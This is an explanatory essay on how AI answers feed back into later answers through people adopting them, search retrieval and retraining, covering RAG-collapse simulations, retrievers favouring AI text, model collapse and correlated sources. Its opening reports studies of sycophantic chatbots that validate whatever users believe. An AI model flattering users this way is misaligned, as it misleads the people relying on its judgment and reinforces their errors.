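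People also choose sycophantic models after trying the alternatives. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging AI more often cited objective advice.

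Nearly half of the participants picked one of the other two chatbots, and choosing a chatbot to talk to is different from adopting its answer. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that people sometimes recognise exaggerated agreement and sometimes mistake it for ordinary help.

Still, people are more likely to adopt an answer they already believe, so the answers that enter the source pool depend on who asks. If seven of the retailer's ten managers suspect the courier, and all ten file summaries that match what they already believe, seven of the summaries will blame the courier. To a colleague, the summaries will look like an analysis of the complaints, but they are closer to a poll of the managers.

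### Past success and the cost of checking

People also adopt answers from a source that has given them good results before. In the other part of the BCG field experiment, 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 30% higher. A consultant who had used GPT-4 for a week on such tasks would have had good reason to trust it with the brand case, which looked no harder. No consultant did both parts, so the experiment didn't measure whether trust gained on one kind of task carries over to another.

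An assistant's high overall accuracy can hide low accuracy on hard questions. Suppose an assistant gets 98% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, and a manager asks nine easy questions for every hard one. The assistant is right about 93% of the time overall. A manager who can't tell which questions are hard will be 93% confident in every answer, even though only half of the answers to hard questions are right.

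Trusting a model also makes checking its answers look like a waste of time. Candelon and colleagues sorted the 244 consultants by how they used GPT-4. About 27% handed over the whole task and accepted the output with small edits or none. Another 60% went back and forth with the model throughout. The remaining 14% kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for narrow jobs, such as looking up the formula for a growth rate. This last group was the most accurate, but the consultants chose their own way of working, so its members may have been better at the case to begin with.

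The share who hand over everything may be higher in ordinary offices. Walsh notes in *3 ways to use AI* that the consultants were diligent, motivated people who knew that researchers were watching.

Not checking can be a reasonable choice for the individual. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, model an audience whose members see the same message but face different costs of checking it, and each decides whether to bother. In the simplest version of that decision, checking pays when

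*k* < *q* × *L*,

where *k* is the cost of the check, *q* the chance that the answer is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. If the manager's afternoon on the phone costs £100, the summary has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs £500, the expected loss is £50. The manager sensibly files the summary unchecked.

But a stored mistake can cause more than one loss. With a loop gain of 0.8, each stored summary leads to five adoptions, including its own. If each adoption costs £500 when the claim is wrong, the expected loss is £250, and the phone call would have been worth making. Most of that loss falls on colleagues who read the later summaries, so the manager has little reason to count it.

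### When being right helps

Useful answers are often popular because they are right. Adopting GPT-4's suggestions was a good idea on the shoe tasks, and even the consultants who handed all their work to it might have done well. People also notice when advice fails. Someone whose boiled egg comes out raw won't use the same timing again, and a programmer will usually discard code that crashes.

This kind of correction doesn't have to be perfect for selection to favour the correct answer. Suppose that, in the example of the two rival answers, the labels are at fault and managers catch a share *c* of the wrong courier summaries they would otherwise have adopted. The adoption rate for the courier answer then falls from 0.6 to 0.6(1 − *c*), while the rate for the label answer stays at 0.5. If managers catch more than one in six of those wrong summaries, they adopt the label answer at a higher rate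 than the courier answer.

Below that threshold, correction only slows the wrong answer's spread. If managers catch 5% of the wrong summaries, the courier answer's advantage shrinks from 1.2 to 1.14 per round, and it takes about 17 rounds instead of 12 to reach half the drive.

Correction works best when the outcome comes quickly and the person who adopted the answer can see it. If the manager switches to another courier on Monday and the complaints keep coming all week, the courier probably wasn't the cause. The head of the clothing company, by contrast, might wait years to see whether the investment in the brand paid off, and would never learn how the other two brands would have done with the same money. A recruiter who follows an AI system's advice to reject someone may never find out how good that person was.

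A delay in outcomes matters because the loop keeps running until they arrive. If managers file summaries every month and the first clear outcome takes a year, the courier answer will have grown from 10% of the drive to half of it by then.

People who see an AI fail can also come to distrust everything it writes, and then reject its correct answers along with the wrong ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions of ChatGPT and found users who no longer trusted its evaluations because it would validate any position. This problem appeared in only about 1.29% of the discussions, though many people may lose trust without posting about it.

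Knowing which kinds of question an assistant gets wrong would be more useful. Kellogg, one of the researchers in the BCG studies, recommends that companies let new employees experiment with AI and give them feedback on the results, so that they learn where it works. At the retailer, someone could compare each month's summary with a sample of returned parcels. The manager would learn more from the postcodes than from another month of complaints.

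## How adopted answers return through search and retraining

Once someone has stored an answer, the rest of the loop gain depends on *n*, the number of later answers it reaches, and *p*, the chance that each of them repeats it. When an assistant searches for sources, *n* depends mostly on the retriever and *p* on the model that reads the results. The retriever and the model both sometimes favour AI-written text, which makes an old answer more likely to return than its share of the documents would suggest.

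### The RAG-collapse experiments

The Graphite simulations mentioned earlier tested what happens when a model keeps retrieving its own work. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports 1,528 simulations, covering 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each simulation began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries in Google's search results) had cited for the question. In every round, a model answered the question ten times from the same documents. The researchers then had it expand one or more of those answers, each into an online article that kept the answer unchanged, and added the articles to the sources for later rounds. Such an article is a *self-authored document*, because the model that reads it also wrote it.

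The simulations came in three designs:

- *Replace all*: after each round, new articles replaced every document. This ran for 10 rounds.
- *Replace one*: each round, one article replaced one of the original pages, so some originals lasted for several rounds. This ran for 20 rounds.
- *Search*: each round, one article joined a pool that still contained all the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages. This ran for up to 30 rounds.

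Druck and Smith defined collapse so that small differences in wording didn't matter. For questions that compare named things, such as restaurants, they counted a round as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same ones. For general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they had GPT-5.2 compare ten pairs of answers and counted the round as collapsed if it classified every pair as paraphrases.

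By that standard, 1,216 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. When the researchers added no self-authored documents, the answers didn't collapse. The three designs gave these results with the version of GPT-5.2 that ChatGPT used at the time:

| Design | Comparison questions collapsed, start → end | General questions collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace one | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
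| Search | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

The search design is the most realistic because the articles have to compete with the original pages, which stay available. A larger run of it, with 742 other comparison questions, went from 7% to 74%. In the replace-one design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in collapse on 92% of comparison questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 80%.

GPT-5.2's answers to the question about Twitch streamers are an example of collapse. At the start, Kai Cenat was in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. Druck and Smith then replaced one page per round with an article the model had written. By round five, all ten answers named exactly the same streamers. xQc was now in every answer, while Ninja, who had often appeared at the start, was in none.

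Different streamers survived in each of nine runs of the question, which looks more like drift than selection. Names that began in every answer to a comparison question still dropped out about 7–10% of the time. *Half-Life*, for example, dropped out on a question about the best video games ever made.

The way the models combined their sources probably sped this up. A name usually appeared in more answers than documents, and the number of answers levelled off once about five of the ten documents mentioned it. A name in half of the documents can therefore end up in nearly all of the next articles, so it approaches 100% much faster than it would by chance. Questions whose first answers named many different things were more resistant to this, though the correlation was modest (−0.34).

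### Why one self-authored document matters

Collapse often began with the first self-authored article, which had most of the effect of a full set. By round two, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed in the replace-one design, where a single self-authored article made up 10–20% of the documents. In the replace-all design, where every document was self-authored by that round, 28.7% had collapsed.

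The models also cited these self-authored articles at a far higher rate than other sources. The rate was 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for AI-written web pages and 7.4% for human-written ones.

A self-authored article might be a better source than a web page because it answers the exact question, while a web page may address it in only one paragraph. GPT-5.2 graded all the documents and scored the self-authored ones 1.23 points higher on a five-point scale for answering directly, but it scored the two kinds equally on accuracy.

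But quality doesn't explain most of the gap. Among documents with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for the original pages. After Druck and Smith controlled for all eight quality scores, self-authorship still added 26 percentage points to the citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29), while being AI-written but not self-authored added nothing.

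At the retailer, the March review has a similar advantage over the 300 complaints. Each complaint describes one missing sofa, while the review repeats the assistant's last answer to the question the manager keeps asking.

The 26 points could arise because a model favours its own style, or because it favours documents that agree with the answer it would have given anyway. Every self-authored article had both features, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Druck and Smith suggest adding a document that gives a different answer, or testing whether a model also over-cites articles by another model.

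### Own style, AI style or agreement

In experiments reported in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. They mostly chose the AI-written one.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model favoured its own writing most. All five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77–95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time. But the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, and may have been zero (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference, so these models probably had no large preference for their own text. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models might differ.

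Żatuchin found that models preferred AI text in general but showed hardly any preference for their own, while Druck and Smith found the opposite. The content of the documents may explain the difference. Both descriptions in the product test drew on the same facts, so neither was likely to match the model's views much more closely than the other, but an article the model wrote itself repeats its own answer.

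Żatuchin makes a similar point about a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models read one retrieved passage and one that a model had generated. Models preferred their own passages by 14.8 points. But a passage that a model generates restates what that model already believes, so the experiment couldn't separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text it agrees with.

Models' preference for their own text seems to shrink or disappear when a question has a factual answer. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found no significant self-preference when models answered factual questions from supplied passages, but factual accuracy did significantly influence their output.

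In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four models five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 questions. They compared the original pages with thirteen reworked versions, some rewritten by a language model and others shortened by simpler software. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the reworked pages still contained the answer. Once that was taken into account, the models showed no preference for the AI-written versions.

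Agreement therefore seems the more likely cause of most of the 26 points, although nobody has tested this directly. If so, rewriting AI answers in a more human style would not help much. If someone asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article around its list in their own words, the article would have much the same effect. Druck and Smith point out that an AI detector would not flag that article.

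### Retrievers and AI text

A model can cite a document only if the retriever returns it. In Druck and Smith's search simulations, self-authored passages made up a larger share of the retriever's results than of the pool.

Many retrievers convert the question and each document into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and return the documents whose embeddings best match the question's. Developers often train these retrievers on questions paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. A common choice is MS MARCO, a large public collection of such pairs.

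Relevance training can lead retrievers to prefer AI text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained human passages and AI rewrites with the same meaning. The five retrievers that depended most on relevance training ranked the AI versions higher in nearly every case. The other eight had mixed preferences.

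The researchers then trained three of those eight retrievers on MS MARCO, and all three shifted towards favouring AI text. On a scale from −1 (only AI passages at the top) to 1 (only human ones), Contriever fell from 0.280 to 0.012 on the MS MARCO collection. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that Contriever switched from favouring human text to favouring AI text on two other collections after the same training.

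The cause of this preference is less settled. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable, word by word, than other passages. AI text is also more predictable, so a retriever could learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. But Xion and Nejdl found that predictability, measured with the retriever's own encoder, matched relevance hardly better than chance. In Huang and colleagues' data, it correlated with the retrievers' scores at only about −0.02 to −0.03. So predictability alone can't explain much, but the before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that the training matters. They also suggest that the preference is fixable, and Huang and colleagues reduced it by choosing the non-relevant training passages more carefully.

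Older search methods can also favour AI text, especially when it is written to be found. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added up to twenty AI articles per question. A small GPT-5 model wrote the articles from the web pages and was told to act as a search-optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords.

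When the AI articles made up half of the documents, they filled 68% of the top ten places under BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and 76% when a language model did the ranking. When they made up two thirds of the documents, they filled about 80% under either method.

Answer accuracy barely changed, staying at 68% with BM25 and rising from 68% to 70% with the language-model ranker. The AI articles were correct more often than the web pages (67% versus 52%), which helps explain why accuracy didn't fall. When the researchers instead used AI articles with deliberately false details, the language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out of the top ten. BM25 gave them 19% of the top-ten places, but the answering model cited hardly any of them.

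The articles in Yu and colleagues' experiment came from the original pages rather than from earlier answers, so the experiment did not run a loop. It mostly provides evidence about *n*. A retriever can give AI text a larger share of the search results than it has of the documents, and a company that checks only accuracy might not notice.

### From the simulations to the real web

AI-written pages are common among the sources that search tools cite, but estimates of their share vary a lot. Graphite put the share for ChatGPT at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, mostly for "best restaurants" questions. (The 38.9% citation rate for self-authored articles is a separate figure.) In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that about 16% of the cited sources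 were AI-generated.

The kind of question probably explains much of the gap, because marketers have more reason to mass-produce pages about restaurants than about vaccines. The two studies also used different detectors and different mixes of search tools. An earlier Graphite study found that people had written 82% of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. The difference between that figure and the 2026 ones does not reflect growth alone, since the earlier study covered two tools and counted only articles.

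If a high share of the documents a search tool cites are AI-generated, that could reflect what is on the web or a bias in the search tool. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises Kakimov and colleagues' study of Google's AI Overviews on health, money and similar questions. The Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for how high the documents ranked in the search results.

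However, a different model may have written an AI-written page in answer to a different question, so the page is not necessarily self-authored. Druck and Smith could not tell how many of the original pages were self-authored. In one set of their experiments, 39.7% of the original pages were AI-written, yet only about 3% of the comparison questions had collapsed before they added any articles. So far, answers can still vary when the web contains a lot of AI text.

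The simulations also added no new pages except the model's own. On the real web, when a new streamer becomes popular, fans write about it, and those pages compete with the old ones. Druck and Smith left out other new content because including it would have meant guessing at many more settings, but the omission makes it hard to say how fast answers would narrow in practice, or whether they would.

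By design, someone also adopted an answer in every round, so *a* was much higher than it is for most chatbot answers. In two of the designs, the new articles were certain to reach the model. The results concern variety, not accuracy.

Graphite sells advice on visibility in AI search, so it benefits if companies worry about dropping out of AI answers. Druck and Smith have published their raw data, so others can check the results. OpenAI told Axios that it constantly refines its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour. The company may already limit this kind of feedback, although the June figure suggests that ChatGPT was not simply filtering out AI-written pages.

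### Retraining and model collapse

Researchers studied the same problem in retraining before they studied it in search. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and quality in models that train on earlier models' output.

The die from the first section loses variety quickly if someone keeps rolling it ten times and reweighting it to match the results.

Let *H* be the chance that two rolls of the current die differ. For a fair die, *H* is 5/6, or 83%. After reweighting, each new roll amounts to picking one of the ten recorded results at random. Two picks land on the same recorded result one time in ten, and then they must match. Otherwise they land on two separate rolls of the previous die, which differ with probability *H*. On average, therefore,

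*H*′ = 0.9*H*.

After ten rounds, *H* falls to about 29%, and after twenty, to about 10%. With 1,000 rolls per round instead of ten, the factor would be 0.999, and *H* would still be about 82% after twenty rounds.

A language model that trains only on its predecessor's output is in a similar position. Any sample of that output will leave out some rare facts and phrases, so the new model can't learn them. Models also fit their training data imperfectly, which adds errors in each generation.

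The best-known demonstration is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. According to the summary in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), the models first lost the rare parts of the original data (early collapse) and later settled on a much narrower distribution that looked very different from the original (late collapse).

The main reply is that developers keep their old data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, looked at what the developers of Llama, GPT and Phi had disclosed about their training data and found evidence that developers reuse earlier data and add newly collected text to it.

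Keeping the old data makes a large difference even in a simple model. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of data, and random error in one batch gives the estimate a variance of *v*. The first batch is real, and each later batch comes from the previous generation's estimate.

If each new batch replaces the old one, the errors pile up and the variance after *t* generations is *tv*. If the developer keeps every batch, the latest one is only 1/*t* of the data, so its error moves the estimate by 1/*t* as much and adds only *v*/*t*² to the variance. The total is

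*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never exceeds π²/6 times *v*, or about 1.64*v*.

| Generation | Variance if new data replace old | Variance if old data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1*v* | 1*v* |
| 2 | 2*v* | 1.25*v* |
| 10 | 10*v* | 1.55*v* |
| 100 | 100*v* | 1.63*v* |

By the tenth generation, only a tenth of the data is real, but the error is just 55% larger than at the start. Vu and colleagues cite later work that extends the π²/6 limit on this error well beyond simple averages.

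Recent theory mostly supports this reply, but papers differ on how much synthetic data is safe. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replace real data. It also argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more cautious and cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough.

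*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can cause "strong model collapse", meaning that the model stops improving as its developer adds more data. Such a model could still be good, whereas a model that trains only on its own output eventually becomes useless. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from calling both outcomes "collapse". For a developer, stalled improvement may be the more realistic worry.

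Developers cannot fully control how much AI text enters newly collected data. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that about 50% of new online articles are primarily AI-generated, a share that has changed little since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that such counts are messy because many articles are now partly human and partly AI.

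The whole web changes more slowly than its newest pages, and it changes unevenly. Visokay and colleagues found that the least connected sites, which hold about 70% of pages, accounted for nearly 80% of the growth in AI text since late 2021. A developer that favours well-connected sites would therefore collect less AI text, but might also miss the small sites where people write about things nobody else covers.

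Old data also contain nothing about what happened later. They can preserve the variety of film recommendations from 2021, but they can't correct a false claim about a product that came out last month. Garetto and colleagues mathematically modeled how answers to such new questions spread between the web, a search engine, a training set and a language model, and concluded that AI answers can spread faster than people can verify them. Their data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, show that good human answers often take a long time to appear.

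### Models that learn from one another

In most studies of model collapse, a model trains on its own output, but the web contains text from many models. An answer that someone adopts from one company's chatbot can end up in another company's training data.

Vu and colleagues tested this with small language models. In the main experiment, they trained one model on science questions and another on school maths problems, along with a shared set of books. The models then went through up to 15 rounds of further training. In each round, both models generated text, and the researchers mixed that text with the original data in different proportions. The table gives the prediction error of two Llama models with a billion weights each, where lower is better:

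| Test | Start | After 15 rounds, no AI text | Half AI text | Only AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half of the training text was AI-generated, each model got better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. The AI-generated text carried knowledge from private data that the other model had never seen. When all of the training text was AI-generated, the maths model became much worse at maths.

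The models also became more alike when half their training text was AI-written. On science questions, the similarity of their outputs rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical, but it fell to 0.70 when none of the text was AI-written. The half-AI mixture also gave the best results, so a developer looking only at test scores would see an improvement and miss the increased similarity.

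The experiment shows that training on another model's output can spread useful knowledge and reduce variety at the same time. But it used small models on narrow subjects and added no new human text, so we can't infer from it how similar the large commercial models are becoming.

### Speed, reversal and the number of sources

The two routes differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to stop a wrong answer:

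| | Search | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Time before an answer can return | Minutes to days | Usually months |
| Sources behind one answer | Often about ten | The whole training set |
| Tracing the source | Often possible through citations | Usually impossible |
| Removing the source | Takes effect once the index updates | Takes effect in a later model |

Search is more fragile than retraining because it draws on fewer sources. One document in ten can noticeably change an answer, while one page in a training set of billions normally can't. A claim usually needs many copies, or very little competition, to have much influence on a model's weights. In the die example, search is closer to ten rolls per round and retraining to a very large number.

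Search is also easier to correct, but the retailer would have to delete both the March review and the April summary that repeats its claim. Summaries like this are easier to find if they cite the documents behind them.

When an adopted answer returns through retraining, there may be nothing to delete. Druck and Smith note that a model answering from its training can't attribute the answer to a particular document. A developer can filter the data before training the next model, and has more time to do so because retraining is slower than search.

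An answer can also return through both search and retraining. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a new software fault and posts the chatbot's wrong explanation on a forum. Within days, other assistants find the post through search and repeat the explanation, and their users paste it into other forums and help pages. By the time a developer collects data for its next model, there may be forty copies, and the new model can learn the explanation from them. Taking down the original post would then make little difference.

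## How copies come to look like independent confirmation

Forty forum posts that give the same explanation for a software fault look like forty separate reasons to believe it. But if they all repeat one chatbot answer, together they provide only about as much evidence as that answer did.

Counting copies as independent reviews can make someone far too confident. Suppose the retailer's manager thinks it's 50–50 whether the courier is at fault, and a review based on fresh evidence is twice as likely to blame the courier if the courier is at fault as if not. One review that blames the courier moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. Each further independent review that agrees doubles the odds again, so three reviews give 8:1 (89%) and ten give 1,024:1 (99.9%). If nine of the ten copied the first, the manager should still be only 67% sure.

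A copy adds evidence if the person who made it checked the claim first. If the manager had phoned the warehouse before filing the April summary, that summary would have been new evidence, even if it repeated the March one word for word.

### The effective number of sources

Most documents fall somewhere between a pure copy and a fully independent source. Survey statisticians have a formula for such cases, which Kish published in 1965. Suppose *n* documents each estimate the same thing, each estimate has an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two documents have correlation *r*. The average of the *n* estimates then has the variance

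*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have the variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the documents are worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten documents with *r* = 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent sources.

| Correlation of errors | 3 documents | 10 documents | 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
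| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No number of documents can be worth more than 1/*r* independent sources. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to AI-generated scientific results and notes that even a correlation of 0.1 caps the effective number of trials at about ten, whether someone runs 100 or 1,000.

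In the formula, *r* is the correlation between the sources' errors, not how often the sources agree. Two accurate thermometers in the same room will agree even if their errors are unrelated. Estimating *r* requires a set of questions with known answers, to check whether the sources get the same ones wrong, and a single claim that they all repeat isn't enough.

Agreement among AI models can be weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar accuracy.

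Better models can be even less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much separate information as 1.4 independent judges. This effective number was 3.8 for a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models. However, the three strong models' majority vote was right more often than the mixed panel's (93.3% against 91.5%), so a group can have a low effective number and still be the best one available.

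Asking the same model again helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.7 independent ones, and thirty from the same model were typically worth 1.1 to 1.3. The software generated each answer separately, but every answer included the model's misconception about that question. If the retailer's manager asked the assistant thirty times who is to blame, the manager would mostly learn how consistently it blames the courier.

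Models do seem to allow for some of this when they read one another's messages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several agreeing messages moved most models less than the effect of a single message would predict. The same experiments found that a model adopted a wrong answer more often if it already considered that answer plausible. This weakness matters when an assistant reads its own documents, because a review it wrote in March is likely to contain mistakes that it finds plausible.

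### Confirmation by citation

People produced this kind of agreement long before chatbots. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one belief through the medical literature. The belief was that in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed this belief.

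Ten of the papers contained experimental data on the question. Four supported the belief, and all four came from one laboratory. The other six weakened or contradicted it, including two from that same laboratory. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. Nobody published a rebuttal of the six critical papers, but later authors rarely cited them.

Much of the belief's apparent support came from papers with no data of their own. Greenberg counted *citation paths*, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. By 2007, the network contained 220,553 supportive paths, and 95% of them ran through four review articles by one research group. Supportive citations had increased sevenfold since 1996, while supportive paths had increased 777-fold. The path count exaggerates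 the growth because one new citation can extend thousands of existing paths.

Claims also became firmer as later papers cited them. One paper suggested that the amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Another paper had found none of the relevant proteins in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

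Greenberg's evidence shows that the number of papers repeating the belief was a poor guide to whether it was true, but it doesn't prove that the belief was false. More recently, in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) examined 3,693 documents to trace the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document that gave the figure without support or didn't contain it at all.

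Puy and colleagues then recalculated both figures from the available datasets. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, and its share of wheat and maize from 18% to 50%. So 70% may well be about right for water, but decades of repetition have made it look far more precise than the data allow.

A claim on Wikipedia can end up supported by a copy of itself. An editor adds an unsourced statement, a journalist copies it, and another editor cites the journalist's article as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011. In one case from 2008, a student wrote in the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. Several British newspapers repeated the name, as did books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge.

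Another example shows how hard such a claim can be to remove. In 2009, someone on Wikipedia gave the wrong release year for a Casio watch, 1991 instead of 1989, and the BBC repeated it two years later. People who asked primary sources were repeatedly told 1989, but the wrong year stayed because Wikipedia usually treats the BBC as reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after an American television station covered the mistake in 2019, which gave them a source to cite.

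A reader can compare the newspaper's sentence with Wikipedia's and notice the resemblance. But a language model words each answer differently, so ten summaries based on one guess can look like the work of ten people.

### A model of people and an AI that learn from one another

Citation networks grow in one direction, from old papers to new ones, but in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues model a loop in which people learn from an AI while the AI learns from them. *Lock-in* means that a belief is dominant and very hard to dislodge, even with contrary evidence.

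The model has *N* agents, one of which is the AI. All of them try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the share of late sofas that are the courier's fault. Each round has the following steps:

1. Every agent makes a private observation, which is correct on average but has a random error. The errors are independent of one another.
2. Each agent averages its own observations into a private belief. After *t* rounds, this belief deserves the weight of *t* observations.
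3. Each agent combines its private belief with what the others told it in the last round. The result is its *aggregate belief*, a weighted average in which a more confident agent gets more weight.
4. The agents report their aggregate beliefs and how confident they are. They don't report their private beliefs, so nobody can see how much of a report came from other agents.

A *trust matrix* sets how much each agent discounts the others. Its entry *w*ᵢⱼ is the trust that agent *i* places in agent *j*. At 0, *i* ignores *j*. At 1, *i* takes *j*'s stated confidence at face value, and at 0.1 it counts only a tenth of it. If *p*ᵢ is the number of observations behind agent *i*'s private belief and *q*ᵢ is its total confidence, then in the next round

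*q*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ′ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ.

In the version with one AI, the AI trusts each person by λ₁, each person trusts the AI by λ₂, and the people don't talk to one another. With two people, the matrix looks like this (each row shows whom that agent trusts):

| | AI | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Person A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Person B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose every person becomes more confident by one observation's worth. The AI hears this from *N* − 1 people and counts each report at λ₁, so its own confidence rises by (*N* − 1)λ₁. Each person then hears from the AI and counts that at λ₂. After one trip round the loop, the original unit of confidence has come back as

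(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

units, although nobody has observed anything new. If this product is below one, the echo fades. If it is above one, the echo grows with every trip, much as adoptions do when loop gain is above one.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold lies at (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. At or below it, the agents' beliefs settle on the truth. Above it, they are certain to settle on some other value. (The theorem as printed is about the private beliefs, but those always approach the truth, since they contain only the agent's own observations. The proof is about the aggregate beliefs.)

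The threshold for lock-in is low. With 101 agents and trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Trust slightly above 0.1 is enough to cause lock-in, even though agents still discount one another by almost 90%.

After 100 rounds of the model with trust of 0.09 each way, each person is as confident as if they had made about 520 observations. With trust of 0.11, they are as confident as if they had made about 830,000, although all 101 agents together have made only 10,100. Real evidence arrives at a steady rate while the echo grows exponentially, so a new observation soon has almost no weight.

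### The assumption that does the work

In the model, each person treats the AI's view as independent of their own. But the AI's view includes what that person told it earlier, as well as its own answers to everyone else that came back to it, and nobody in the model subtracts any of this.

Without that assumption, trusting the AI would do no harm. If every agent passed on only its new observations, the AI could pool them without counting any twice, and after 100 rounds each person would have 10,100 observations to draw on instead of their own 100. People would then do best to trust the AI completely. Discounting the AI's view by a fixed percentage is a poor substitute for knowing which part of it repeats information already counted.

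The theorem also covers less than the phrase "false belief" suggests, because it counts any value other than the exact truth as false. In the example with trust of 0.11, early observations from many people determine where the belief settles. The result is about as accurate as an average of more than 1,000 observations, and more accurate than anything one person could have worked out alone in 100 rounds. The harm is that people are far too sure of this belief and can't improve it or notice if the courier changes.

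Real loops could settle much further from the truth than in the model, because the model assumes that private observations are right on average. The customers' complaints are not. Most of them blame the courier because the courier is the only part of the delivery that customers see.

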